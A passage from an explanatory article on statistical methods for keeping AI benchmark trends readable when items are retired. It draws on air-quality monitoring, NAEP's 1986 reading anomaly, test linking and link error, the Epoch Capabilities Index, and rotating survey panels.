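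If a and b are both zero, selection does not depend on smoke, and the joint model gives the same smoke estimates as an ordinary one. If they are positive, officials favoured smokier places. Other influences on selection include changes over time in the size of the network, whether another site was running nearby, and whether the site itself had run the year before. Having run the year before multiplied a site's odds of running by nearly 500, as one would expect when new sites are expensive to set up.

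Watson and colleagues fitted the model three times. They first set a and b to zero, then estimated them for the 1,466 sites that had run at some point, and finally added thousands of imaginary sites across Great Britain. The table compares the fits, with 95% credible intervals. The odds are calculated from the published values of a.

| | Selection ignored | Observed sites only | Imaginary sites added |
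|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of regional smoke (a) | 0 | 0.66 (0.34 to 0.99) | 2.77 (2.76 to 2.79) |
| Odds of running where regional smoke is twice as high | same | 1.6 times | 6.8 times |
| Average for the 1,466 sites | baseline | almost unchanged | little change |
| Average for Great Britain | baseline | almost unchanged | about a quarter |

One of the paper's tables gives the middle estimate of a as 0.62, not 0.66, but both are clearly above zero. The effect of a site's own deviation from its region was much smaller, at 0.06, and its interval included zero. Officials therefore seem to have favoured smoky regions more than unusually smoky spots within a region.

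### Why the network average barely moved

The evidence of selective closure was clear, but correcting for it made almost no difference for the 1,466 sites. Watson and colleagues attribute this to the length of the sites' records and the smoothness of the decline. Sites averaged 12 consecutive years of readings, and none had fewer than six. The model fits a smooth curve with a level, a slope and a bend to each site's readings on the logarithmic scale, and also uses data from neighbouring sites. A dozen readings are usually enough to determine such a curve, so knowing that a site closed adds very little information.

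When a site has few readings, its closure can be evidence of how smoky it is. Suppose half the sites in a region are clean, with 10 µg/m³ of smoke, and half are smoky, with 20. One site has a single reading that fits both levels equally well, so an analyst who ignores closures would estimate 15. But if officials know the area and close 80% of the clean sites and 20% of the smoky ones, a closed site with this reading has an 80% chance of being clean, and the best estimate is 12. With twelve readings, the analyst would probably already know which kind of site it was, and the closure would add almost nothing.

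Long records don't help if the trend is irregular. For example, officials might close a site because a nearby factory is about to shut, and smoke there would then fall in a way that the earlier readings don't predict. The general framework allows for decisions based on the future, but the UK analysis assumes that officials reacted to the previous year.

Watson and colleagues found that ignoring selection caused almost no bias in simulations with long site lifetimes and straight-line trends. The bias could be large when lifetimes were short and the smoke pattern changed independently each year. They expect the joint model to matter most for mobile monitors, which may take only one reading in each place.

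A retired benchmark item's old results are most useful if many models were tested on it and later models improve in a regular way. If maintainers retire an item after testing two models, its difficulty is uncertain, and the decision to retire it may carry information beyond those two results.

### Places that never had a monitor

The average for Great Britain fell to about a quarter because much of the country had no monitors nearby. The ordinary model has no readings from the Scottish Highlands, so it assigns them roughly the average of the monitored sites, although the region has little industry and few people. The joint model treats the lack of monitors as evidence of clean air. It infers from the rest of the country that officials favoured smoky regions, and applies that relationship to places without monitors.

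A lower estimate for the Highlands is plausible, but how much lower depends heavily on that extrapolation. The credible intervals there are wide enough to include the ordinary model's estimates at their upper ends. The narrow interval around 2.77 doesn't remove this uncertainty, because it assumes that the form of the model is correct. Officials may have left the Highlands without monitors simply because few people live there. Watson and colleagues expect that including population density and industry in both equations would explain much of the apparent preference for smoky sites, possibly enough to make the readings missing at random.

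The choice of target population also changes the direction of the bias. The operating sites were cleaner than the average of all 1,466 sites until around 1982 and smokier after that. But they were smokier than Great Britain as a whole throughout, with about 85–90% of them in areas above the national average. The model uses a single value of a for all years, and Watson and colleagues acknowledge that one that changed over time would describe this history better.

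An average over land area may not be the right target for a network meant to track people's exposure, so Watson and colleagues also weighted the estimates by population, using a map based on the 2011 census. For 1966, the estimated share of people exposed to more than 34 µg/m³, the later European guide value, was 89% with only the observed sites and 73% with the imaginary sites added. This correction is smaller than the one for land area because most people lived closer to a monitor than people in the Highlands did, but it still depends on what the model assumes about places without monitors.

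### Why weighting gave a much larger correction

For the same network, Zidek and colleagues' weighting lowered the estimated 1996 average from 9.8 to 1.1 µg/m³. Neither paper explains why this correction is so much larger than the joint model's correction for the observed sites. The difference in target populations (624 sites from 1970 for Zidek and colleagues, 1,466 for Watson and colleagues) seems unlikely to account for such a large gap.

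A more likely explanation is how each method accounts for the closed sites. Weighting uses their readings to estimate each site's chance of staying open, but its 1996 average includes only readings from surviving sites. As the previous section showed, excess weight on those readings could have produced most of the correction by itself. The joint model instead predicts each closed site's missing readings from its own earlier readings and those of its neighbours, so it doesn't need large weights.

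This makes the joint model's result more believable for the observed sites, but doesn't prove it right. At most 225 of the 1,466 sites were running in 1996, so about 85% of the values behind that year's average are predictions. If a site closed in 1981 and smoke there then fell by 5% a year, but the model assumed 10%, the prediction for 1996 would be less than half the true level. Watson and colleagues found that more flexible trends didn't improve the fit, but they could only check this against years when a site was running.

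Zidek and colleagues' straight-line method also predicted closed sites from their past readings, and gave an average of 2.4 µg/m³ for 1996. It fitted each site separately, sometimes from only a few readings, whereas the joint model combines information across sites and allows the decline to slow. Both methods kept the closed sites' history, so keeping it doesn't by itself determine the estimate.

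### When retirement depends on unseen scores

Researchers in educational testing have built models similar in structure to the smoke model. Students may skip questions they expect to get wrong, so whether an answer is missing can depend on what it would have been. In *A multidimensional latent class IRT model for non-ignorable missing responses*, Bacci and Bartolucci (2014) give each student a tendency to respond as well as one or more abilities, and apply their model to a university entrance test. In *An IRT-based Model for Omitted and Not-reached Items*, Guo and Xu (2019) link missing answers to ability through a correlation. When they simulated data in which the gaps depended on the missing answers, their model fitted better than one that ignored the dependence.

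*An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) simulated an extreme case by hiding every failure on some items while leaving the successes visible. It reports that its method still estimated the models' underlying scores accurately. But those items kept results for the models that passed them, whereas a retired item has no results for later models.

In real data, a good fit can't establish how retirement depends on unseen scores, because two models can fit the recorded results equally well and make different predictions for the gaps. A *sensitivity analysis* tests how much this matters. The analyst adds an unknown shift, δ, to the prediction for each retired item:

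log(P/(1 − P)) = θ − z + δ.

A δ of zero means the retired items follow the same pattern as the survivors. The surviving results contain no information about δ, so the analyst tries several values and checks whether the conclusion changes.

In the ten-item example, the estimated average rises from 58.0% to 73.6% if δ is zero. To cancel that rise, the new model's score on the easy items would have to fall from 90% to 57.5%. That requires a δ of about −3, which makes the odds of success a twentieth of those predicted. If the maintainers had retired the two hard items instead, no value of δ could cancel the rise. The average would be 68.6% if the new model always failed both items and 88.6% if it always passed them, so the model must have improved, by somewhere between 10.6 and 30.6 points.

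## How can old and new versions of a benchmark be put on one scale?

Maintainers who retire items usually add new ones, and a new item has no past results to model. In the earlier example, replacing the four easy items with harder ones lowered the published average from 58% to 45% even though the model improved. *Linking* means finding a conversion between the scores on two versions of a test. It requires an *anchor*, either an item that appears in both versions or a model tested on both.

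### A shift and a stretch

In item response theory, the predicted score depends on the difference between a model's ability and an item's difficulty, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Analysts often set it at the average difficulty of the items, so two versions of a benchmark analysed separately have different zeros.

In the ten-item example, a medium item then has a difficulty of 0.44 on the old version's scale, and the year-1 model has an ability of 0.44. The new version is harder, so the zero point of its scale is higher. On that scale, the same medium item has a difficulty of −1.32, and the year-2 model has an ability of −0.22. Someone who compared the two abilities directly would wrongly conclude that the newer model was worse.

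The six items in both versions are the anchors. Each has a difficulty 1.76 higher on the old scale than on the new one, so adding 1.76 converts any new figure to the old scale. The year-2 model's ability becomes 1.54, a gain of 1.10 over the year-1 model, which is the correct tripling of the odds. With z for the difficulty of an item, the conversion is

old z = new z + B, where B = anchors' mean old z − anchors' mean new z.

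The units can differ too, for instance if the analyst sets the standard deviation of the tested models' abilities to 1 each time and the second group of models is more varied. The conversion then needs a stretch as well as a shift:

old z = A × new z + B,

where A is the standard deviation of the anchors' old difficulties divided by that of their new ones, and B is their mean old difficulty minus A times their mean new difficulty. If the standard deviations are 1.5 and 1.2, A is 1.25, and a gap of 0.4 between two models on the new scale equals a gap of 0.5 on the old one.

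The same formulas work with models as anchors, with model abilities replacing item difficulties. Common models can link two versions that share no items, but someone has to run them on both versions, which is impossible if a developer has withdrawn the models. Common items avoid this problem as long as the old results on them still exist.

### How uncertain is a link?

Real anchors do not all shift by the same amount. Suppose the six shifts are 1.26, 1.36, 1.56, 1.96, 2.16 and 2.26. Their mean is still 1.76, but six other items would probably have given a different mean. The *link error* measures this uncertainty:

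link error = standard deviation of the anchors' shifts / √(number of anchors).

Here the link error is 0.42/√6, or 0.17. With only six anchors, a 95% interval extends about 2.6 link errors either way, so the gain of 1.10 could be anywhere from 0.65 to 1.54, which corresponds to a 1.9-fold to 4.7-fold rise in the odds of success. Halving the link error takes four times as many anchors. Running the models more often reduces it only to the extent that the shifts differ because of chance variation in the results. Comparisons between two models on the same version have no link error.

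In the September 2026 revision of the Artificial Analysis index, models scored on both versions can serve as anchors. Between versions 4.1.1 and 4.3, four models' scores fell by 8, 12, 13 and 14 points, an average of 11.75 with a standard deviation of 2.6. The link error, which is the uncertainty in the average change, is therefore 1.3 points, but an individual model can differ from the average, as GPT-6 Astra did. A fifth model that scored 58 on the old version would be expected to score about 46 on the new one, with a 95% range of roughly 37 to 56. That range is too wide to be much use for ranking the leading models.

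Link error measures only how much the anchors disagree. If every anchor shifted by the same amount for the wrong reason, the link error would be zero even though the link was wrong.

### Choosing anchors after seeing the results

After a retirement, the items common to both versions are the survivors, so the retirement rule also chooses the anchors. In the earlier example of regression to the mean, an unchanged model's score on the 1,500 surviving items rose from 46.7% to 50%. Linking the versions through those items would give the model a false gain of 0.13 in log-odds and make every new item look 0.13 harder than it is. The link error would be only about 0.04 because there are so many anchors. Rerunning the old model on the anchors after choosing them would remove the bias.

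Evaluators can also reintroduce selection bias by dropping anchors that shift too much. Leakage can be a good reason to drop one. If one of six anchors leaks into the training data and the new model's log-odds on it rise by an extra 3, the estimated gain goes up from 1.10 to 1.60, which is a fivefold rise in the odds instead of a threefold one. But a large shift can also be chance or real progress. If the evaluators drop the anchors with shifts of 2.16 and 2.26, although neither had leaked, the estimated gain falls to 0.87. The link error also falls, from 0.17 to 0.15, so the worse estimate looks more precise. Evidence of leakage that does not depend on the score, such as a model reproducing the item's text, is a safer reason to drop an anchor.

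Choosing the most stable items has a similar effect on the link error. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) looks for test items whose difficulty changes in translation. It puts English and each other language on one scale by using as anchors the quarter of items whose difficulty rankings varied least across languages. This keeps erratic items out of the link, but some items will have looked stable by luck. If difficulty shifts follow a bell curve and an analyst keeps the quarter nearest the middle, the kept items have less than a fifth of the spread of the full set, so a link error calculated from them would be far too small.

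### How errors build up over several versions

There may be no single version that is informative about both the oldest and the newest models, because the old models fail nearly all of the hard items and the new ones solve nearly all of the easy items. Analysts therefore link version 1 to version 2, then version 2 to version 3, and so on. If the link errors are independent, the total error grows with the square root of the number of links. Four links with an error of 0.17 each give a total error of 0.35, and nine give 0.52.

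Errors build up faster when they all go in the same direction. If leaked anchors add 0.1 to the apparent gain at every revision, nine revisions add 0.9, almost as much as the year-2 model's improvement in the ten-item example. Changes that stretch the scale multiply across revisions. If each of five revisions widens the differences between models by 10% and the analyst corrects only for shifts, differences on the last version will be 61% too large compared with the first.

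School testing programs have long used such chains. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) has tested national samples of American students since 1969. It originally reported the percentage of students who answered each question correctly, and published some of the questions after each round. Haertel (2016) explains in *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments* that published questions were never reused and had to be replaced. NAEP retired about half of the mathematics questions after the first mathematics round, in 1972–73, and about a third after the second, in 1977–78. Averages over groups of questions were hard to compare between years because each year's average covered a different set.

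When the Educational Testing Service took over the National Assessment of Educational Progress in 1983, it used item response theory to connect the old results to the new. For mathematics, this worked only as far back as the second round. To add the first round, analysts took the questions used in both rounds, converted the percentages correct to log-odds and fitted a line, which allows for both a shift and a stretch. They could not link the 1969–70 writing test to the 1984 one, so the published writing trend started in 1984.

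### The 1986 reading anomaly

NAEP's 1986 reading test shows that even repeated questions can fail as anchors. *The 1986 NAEP Design* (Messick, 1985) lists the changes planned for that year, including a new definition of the eligible ages, testing in a single spring period instead of at three points in the school year, and covering four subjects.

NAEP's 1985-86 reading results suggested that reading had declined substantially since 1984 among 9- and 17-year-olds but improved slightly among 13-year-olds (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988, *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*). NAEP's director called the drops "unbelievable" (Rothman, 1988, *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts*, in *Education Week*). He said everyone would have noticed a reading problem if the drops had been real. Results in other subjects looked normal, and test publishers and states told officials of no similar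 declines on their own reading tests. NAEP delayed publication and looked for a cause. Its staff considered whether the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, which happened on a day of testing, had upset the students.

Beaton and colleagues ruled out mistakes in sampling, scaling and quality control. They could not rule out the changes to the assessment or estimate their effect from the existing data. Every student in 1984 had taken the test under the old conditions and every student in 1986 under the new ones, so no comparison could separate the effect of the conditions from differences between the two groups of students.

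An outside panel of experts reached a firmer conclusion, blaming the anomaly on changes in the test's design and administration, according to Rothman (1988), *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*. Students had taken the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the year than the 1984 one and had answered more background questions. The gap between low and high scorers was also much wider in 1986, so adding a constant to every score would not have corrected the results.

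The panel suspected that the 1984 average had been too high as well. School reforms in 1983 might have led more weak students to drop out, which would have raised the average of the 17-year-olds still at school. This is the same bias as in a shrinking benchmark, except that test-takers leave instead of items. One member, the reading researcher Jeanne Chall, dissented, arguing that the declines were real and that a shift away from teaching phonics might have harmed weaker young readers.

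To find out whether a fall in scores came from the tests or the students, NAEP gave both the 1984 and the 1986 tests to students in 1988. Suppose one random group scores 60% under the old conditions and another scores 56% under the new ones in the same year. Because the groups are alike, the 4-point gap must come from the tests, apart from chance. If the published scores had fallen by 5 points, a change in the students would account for only 1 of them.

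*‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990) summarises the findings of *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990). According to this summary, average reading performance declined slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986, then returned to its 1984 level by 1988. The large drops in the 1986 results probably arose because that year's test put the 1984 questions in a different context. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues still described the results as not fully understood, and NAEP left 1986 out of its trend. They offered the rule "When measuring change, do not change the measure", and recommended using new questions to measure long-term trends only after two consecutive assessments had included them.

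*Context Effects*, part of NAEP's later technical documentation, warns that changes in time pressure and in the surrounding questions can cause unacceptably large errors in measurements of small changes. When NAEP updated its long-term tests in 2004, it ran the old and new procedures side by side. Haertel reports that their results differed by just a few points and that this preserved the trend.

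For AI models, the conditions include the wording of the prompt, the tools available, the time limit and the software that runs the test. If these change, a benchmark can lose its anchors even if it keeps every question. In the audit of tool-calling models described earlier, rewording the prompts changed results far more than rerunning them did. Rerunning an old model under the new conditions therefore gives a stronger anchor than its stored score.

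### Too few common models

In August 2026, Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, used models as anchors to check two real links. His method is a simple regression:

g(new score) = α + β × g(old score) + error,

where g converts the scores to a chosen scale. If β is 1, the new version differs from the old one by a shift. If it is above 1, differences between models are larger on the new version.

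The first link connects versions 1.0 and 1.1 of METR's time horizon, using the logarithms of seven AI systems' horizons. Costa estimated the slope, β, at 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390. At that slope, a doubling of the horizon on the old version corresponds to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. The result did not depend on any single system; leaving out each in turn gave slopes between 1.126 and 1.275.

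The slope also fits METR's published trends. Dividing the old doubling times of 165 and 109 days by 1.206 gives 137 and 90 days, close to the 131 and 89 that METR reported for the revised tasks. Both calculations use overlapping results from the same organisation, so this is not independent confirmation. But it suggests that a stretch in the scale accounts for most of the apparent speed-up between the versions, although it does not establish which version has the better scale.

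The second link connects MMLU and MMLU-Pro through six systems. Here the answer depends on how Costa expressed the scores:

| Scale for the scores | Estimated β |
|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0.976 |
| Probit (based on the bell curve) | 1.043 |
| Percentages | 1.312 |
| Logarithm of the percentage | 1.984 |

On the first two scales, MMLU-Pro looks like a shifted MMLU, but on the others it looks stretched. For example, if the harder test lowers every model's log-odds by 1, a model at 85% falls to 68% and a model at 70% falls to 46%, so an equal shift in log-odds widens the gap between them from 15 to 21 percentage points. MMLU-Pro also has different questions, answer options and reasoning demands, so Costa treats the comparison as a stress test of linking rather than a proper conversion.

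A slope close to 1 is weak evidence that no stretch occurred. With only six systems, the 95% interval on the log-odds scale runs from 0.793 to 1.159. Costa calculates that a stretch had to be about 25% for either link to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a 10% stretch equally reliably would take about 31 systems for the METR link and 23 for the MMLU link, assuming the additional systems were as noisy and as widely spread as the present ones. Doubling the spread improves precision as much as quadrupling the number of systems, so a few old, weak models could be more useful as anchors than many similar new ones.

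Costa's paper is a single-author preprint, and he describes its 62 systems as a selected sample, not a census. His regression treats the old scores as exact, although they also contain error. Error in the old scores alone pulls the slope towards 0, and error that both versions share tends to pull it towards 1, so the METR stretch could be larger than he estimates. Chance could also explain much of the stretch, because the interval comes so close to 1. METR re-estimated 14 models, so it may be possible to base the link on twice as many systems.

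The audit also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in its record (73%) came from METR's current time-horizon programme. An error in the link between METR's versions would therefore affect much of the evidence people use to forecast AI progress.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Another approach links dozens of benchmarks at once instead of one version to the next. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI updates as new results appear. It treats each benchmark as if it were one large item:

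score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply benchmark scores rise with capability. The function σ turns log-odds into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

Ho and colleagues fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They fixed the scale's zero and units by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. Using a different reference benchmark made little difference. Models with scores on several benchmarks link the benchmarks together, and the main analysis leaves out any model with scores on three or fewer.

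On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65. The formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5. A model one unit more capable than GPT-5 would gain only 4 points on WinoGrande, so harder benchmarks are needed to measure further progress. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The published index uses the same method with different units.

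Using whole-benchmark scores lets the researchers include tests for which nobody has published results on individual items, but it makes the index depend on how items are grouped into benchmarks. If someone split one benchmark into two similar halves, its questions would count about twice as much. The formula also can't account for a change within a benchmark unless the analyst enters the revised version as a separate benchmark with its own difficulty. Suppose trimming SWE-bench Verified raised a model's score from 80% to 95.7%, as in the earlier example, and the analyst kept the old name. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, that would look like a gain of 1.7 units, or about three years of progress. Including other benchmarks would reduce this error but not eliminate it.

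A single capability score also hides specialisation. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test of recognising places from images. Retiring coding benchmarks would therefore tend to lower the estimated capability of Claude models relative to other models.

Ho and colleagues checked whether the trend depends on the choice of benchmarks by refitting the model 100 times, each time leaving out a random portion of them. The median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as with the full set, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. They also compared recent benchmarks on which leading AI companies report scores with recent benchmarks on which they don't. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group, or two to three months of progress, but the difference was not statistically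 significant.

Neither check removes the saturated benchmarks, and no other test in the paper does. Dropping benchmarks at random keeps roughly the same mix of easy and hard ones, but retirement removes mainly easy ones. The collection was also already selective, because Epoch AI's database prioritizes benchmarks that are not yet saturated. It still includes several old ones, such as WinoGrande and MMLU, so the effect of removing saturated benchmarks could be tested. The researchers come closest in simulated data, where they discard scores below 5% or above 95%, but they use those data to study how quickly the method detects an acceleration.

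Removing saturated benchmarks could affect the trend in two ways. Fewer models would connect the early benchmarks to the recent ones, because many of the older models' scores are on saturated benchmarks. Removal could also raise the estimates for the strongest models, if wrong answer keys hold down their scores. If 5% of WinoGrande's keys were wrong, even a perfect model would score about 95%, which the formula converts to a capability of 2.94. A test could remove each benchmark once the best model passes 90%, refit the statistical model and compare the slopes. The researchers have released their code, so others could run this test.

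The estimates also depend on the period covered. Adding the sparse data from before 2023 reduced the estimated rate of progress from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year. It also lowered GPT-5's estimated capability from 2.65 to 2.61, because every refit recalculates all the capabilities and difficulties together.

### Holding the old difficulties fixed

*Fixed-parameter calibration* prevents such changes to the scale. Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, in *Growing Pains*, first use the results of a group of reference models to estimate the item parameters for a few base datasets, such as MMLU and GSM8K. When they add a new dataset, they estimate only its item parameters and hold all the earlier ones fixed.

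In the ten-item example, the six surviving items keep their year-1 difficulties, which give the year-2 model an ability of 1.10, as before. The model solves a new item 25% of the time, which is log-odds of −1.10, so the new item gets a difficulty of 2.20, which is then also kept fixed. If the maintainers later retire the six old items, they can still use the new ones to place later models on the original scale.

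Fixing the parameters of existing items keeps them unchanged when a dataset is added, whereas refitting everything can alter them. This makes a chain of links easier to maintain, but it also makes early mistakes permanent, and errors can still accumulate along the chain. If a leaked anchor had raised the year-2 model's ability to 1.60, the new item's difficulty would be fixed at 2.70, and any later model measured only on such new items would come out 0.50 too high. Costa recommends the method over simply joining leaderboards, but also cites simulations in which small or clustered groups of models gave unstable item estimates.

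*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) also places new items on a fixed scale. It keeps an item as an anchor only if at least one model in a reference panel scores between 20% and 80% on it. Like the small safety tests described earlier, a set of anchors chosen this way may not show that a later model has lost an old skill.

Using anchors also assumes that a new model's ability lies within the panel's range, which the next leading model may exceed. In that case, the method generates new items near the point where that model starts to fail and uses them to extend the scale. If the model passes nearly all the anchors, its ability on the old scale is uncertain, which makes the new items' difficulties uncertain too. For example, if it passes 98 of 100 tries on the hardest anchors, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 93% to 99.8%. The abilities at those two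 rates differ by more than 3 units of log-odds, or about three times the whole gain in the ten-item example.

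## How should items be retired so that the trend stays readable?

Weighting, statistical models and linking all need things such as old results, known retention probabilities or models tested on both versions. These usually take little effort to keep at the time, but they are easily lost and difficult or impossible to recover later. The steps below are in the order a maintainer would take them, from defining the average to publishing the results.

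### Decisions to make before the results come in

The first step is to write down the target population. If it is the original items, a solved item still belongs in the average after retirement, so someone has to keep estimating scores on it. If it is the work users bring to a model, the maintainer needs evidence about that work and has to update the mix of items as the work changes. If it is an underlying ability, the maintainer has to define which skills count. This step takes little effort, but it limits which scores can be reported as one trend. For example, a maintainer who chose the original 1,000 items can't present a score on the hardest 600 as a continuation of the series.

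The next step is to write the retirement rule before running the models whose results will trigger it. For example, the maintainer might review the items every January and retire any that three leading models from different developers have each passed on all four attempts. This rule depends only on recorded results, so an analyst who has them can model the missing scores without guessing at the maintainer's motives. Writing the rule in advance also prevents the maintainer from choosing a threshold that favours a particular model.

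A fixed review date keeps the timing of revisions independent of results. Artificial Analysis, by contrast, brought forward changes to its index because leading models were advancing quickly. With a fixed date, however, a saturated benchmark may stay in use for months. A fixed rule may also handle some items badly, so maintainers will sometimes need to make exceptions and record them.

The rule should cover faulty items too. Reviewers should check a random sample of passes as well as the failures, to avoid the one-sided corrections described earlier. This means paying experts to check many answers that turn out to be correct.

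### Separate runs and a log of removals

The maintainer should use one set of runs to decide which items to retire and another to score the models. In the earlier example with 1,600 items, using the same runs for both made an unchanged model seem to improve from 46.7% to 50%. If the model has attempted each item eight times, the maintainer can use four attempts to choose which items to retire and the other four to score it. The expected score on the surviving items is then 50% from the start.

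Splitting existing attempts needs no extra runs, but it makes the published score less precise. Running the model four more times on each of the 1,500 remaining items would avoid that loss, but it would take 6,000 more attempts. Only models whose results influenced which items were retired need separate runs.

Each removal should go into a log with its date, the item's results so far and the reason, because the reason determines what an analyst should do next:

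- A solved item stays in the target population, so its score still needs an estimate.
- An item with no correct answer leaves the population, and the maintainer recalculates earlier scores without it.
- A leaked item still represents part of the population, but new results on it are unreliable and the maintainer needs a substitute.
- An item with a wrong answer key can stay in use once the maintainer has corrected the key and regraded old answers.

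The log takes little work unless an item has several problems, in which case the maintainer should record them all.

### Keeping a random share of the retired items

Maintainers can then choose some of the solved items at random and keep running them on every new model. Gupta, Ross and colleagues (2024) did something similar with three multiple-choice tests in *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets*. They counted a question as easy if seven leading open models all answered it correctly with more than 80% confidence. They removed most of the easy questions but kept a random 10%, partly in case future models lost the ability to answer them. They labelled the questions they kept so that others could analyse them later.

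Their method also removes near-duplicates and questions that all the models could answer from the options alone. Altogether it cut 68.9% of ARC, a set of school science questions, and 43.0% of MMLU. The ranking of 29 models barely changed, but scores fell. Qwen2-72B, for example, dropped from 93.9% to 83.0% on ARC and from 84.1% to 74.3% on MMLU. Gupta and colleagues plan to reapply the filter as models improve, which could lower scores each time.

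Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items and the best model solves 97% of the 400 easiest. If the maintainers retire those 400 but keep a random 40 in use, the standard error for the whole group is

√(0.97 × 0.03/40) = 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points.

The group makes up 40% of the benchmark, so this adds an error of about 1.1 points to the overall score. The true error is slightly lower because the 40 items come from a group of only 400. Testing each new model now requires 640 items instead of 600, which is still 36% fewer than the original 1,000.

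The precision depends mainly on the number of items kept, not the percentage. The table assumes in each case that 40% of the items are saturated at 97% and that the maintainers keep a tenth of those:

| Items in benchmark | Saturated | Kept at random | Error on saturated group | Error added to overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 4 | 8.5 points | 3.4 points |
| 1,000 | 400 | 40 | 2.7 points | 1.1 points |
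| 10,000 | 4,000 | 400 | 0.9 points | 0.3 points |

On a small benchmark, it may be better to keep all the solved items.

Each kept item also has to be weighted by the number of original items it represents. In the 1,000-item example, suppose the year-1 model solved 300 of the 600 harder items, for an overall score of 68.8%. The next model solves 400 of the harder items and 39 of the 40 easy items still in use. A plain average over the 640 items is 68.6%, which looks like no progress. Counting each easy item ten times gives 79.0%.

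With these weights, a single failure on an easy item lowers the overall score by one point, so the sample gives only a rough warning of lost skills. If a new model's success rate on the 400 easy items had fallen from 97% to 90%, it would fail about four of the 40 sampled items on average, instead of about one. Maintainers who investigate whenever they see at least four failures would notice this decline 58% of the time, and would have a false alarm 3% of the time if there were no decline.

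After an alarm, the maintainers can run the other 360 retired items. But if they do this only after bad results and replace the published estimate with the full result, they will correct samples that scored too low by chance but not those that scored too high, so the series will tend to be slightly too high. They can avoid this by always keeping the sample estimate in the main series and reporting the full run separately.

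Testers should keep every red-team probe that has exposed a serious weakness, along with a random tenth of the rest, because a random tenth of all the probes would have a 90% chance of leaving out the one that works best. When they calculate the average, they count each probe kept for exposing a serious weakness once and each randomly kept probe ten times.

### Rotating panels in official surveys

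Official statisticians have long replaced part of a sample on a schedule. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Population Survey*, which measures US unemployment, starts with about 74,000 addresses a month and completes about 54,000 interviews. Its sample has eight *rotation groups*, each representative of the whole population. A group takes part for four months, leaves for eight and returns for another four, so 75% of the sample is the same from one month to the next and 50% from one year to the next.

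A group leaves because its time is up, whatever its members' answers were, so this schedule does not create the kind of bias that comes from retiring solved items. The overlap also makes changes easier to measure, since, as the Census Bureau's *Basic CPS Household Nonresponse* explains, it makes estimates from different months positively correlated. If each average has variance σ², a share k of the sample is common to both dates and the correlation between a unit's two results is ρ, then

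variance of the change = 2σ²(1 − kρ).

With a correlation of 0.8, a 75% overlap reduces the standard error of the change by 37% compared with two separate samples, and a 50% overlap reduces it by 23%.

A benchmark maintainer could divide the items into random groups and retire each group after a fixed term. However, evaluators would keep running solved items until their term ended, and would lose some items that still distinguish models well. Using this schedule only for the random sample of solved items would largely avoid both problems.

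Rotation can also reveal leakage. The Census Bureau notes that survey conditions differ between rotation groups and illustrates the effect of how long a group has been in the sample. Benchmark items that have been in use longer have had more chances to leak. Suppose a new model scores 75% on a group of 200 items that has been in use for three years, but 65% on 200 comparable items that have never been used. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 3% of the time, so leakage would be a likely explanation.

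When the survey needs an entirely new sample, the Bureau of Labor Statistics introduces it gradually. It began the latest replacement in April 2025, at one rotation group a month, and planned to finish in July 2026. This works because the old and new groups represent the same kind of population. But new benchmark items are usually harder than the ones they replace, so introducing them gradually would turn a visible break in the series into a slow decline that readers could mistake for a change in the models.

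Keeping retired items in use also increases the risk of leakage, because every test on a developer's servers exposes the text again. For solved items, the direct effect on the score is small. If all 40 easy items leaked and the model then passed every one, its overall score would rise by only 1.2 points. The greater risk is that a model could lose the skill the items test and still pass by repeating memorised answers. Maintainers can reduce this risk by swapping in some of the other 360 items, provided those items are unpublished. Retired items should therefore stay private as long as the maintainers might need them.

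### Publishing the series side by side

Suppose that in year 2 the maintainers also add 400 new, harder items. The year-2 model solves a third of these, and the year-1 model solves 20% when the maintainers rerun it. Along with the earlier results, this gives three series:

| Series | Year-1 model | Year-2 model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, with easy items estimated from the random 40 | 68.8% | 79.0% | +10.2 points |
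| New version, with 600 old and 400 new items | 38.0% | 53.3% | +15.3 points |
| Linked ability scale, in log-odds | 0 | 0.69 | +0.69 |

In the linked series, the gain of 0.69 comes from the 600 shared items, on which the year-2 model has twice the year-1 model's odds of success. If the maintainers published only the latest version each year, readers would see a drop from 68.8% to 53.3%.

The old series depends on a small sample of easy items, the new series has no history before the change, and the linked series relies on a statistical model and has a link error. Publishing all three lets readers check whether the trends point in the same direction. This requires running at least one old model on the new items, and ideally several, because a link based on only a few anchors can be very uncertain.

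### Old items on new models, and old models on new items

Benchmark maintainers can still run a retired item on a new model, whereas an air-quality agency can't recover the readings it missed while a site was closed. If the maintainers discover in 2028 that retiring an item in 2026 was a mistake, they can test the latest model on it and add the missing result, provided they kept the item, its grader and the software.

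Once a developer withdraws a model, nobody can test it on new items unless the developer restores access. Anthropic addresses part of this problem in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025). It commits to keeping the *weights* (the numbers a model learned in training) of every publicly released model, and of future models that it uses significantly in-house, for at least the lifetime of the company.

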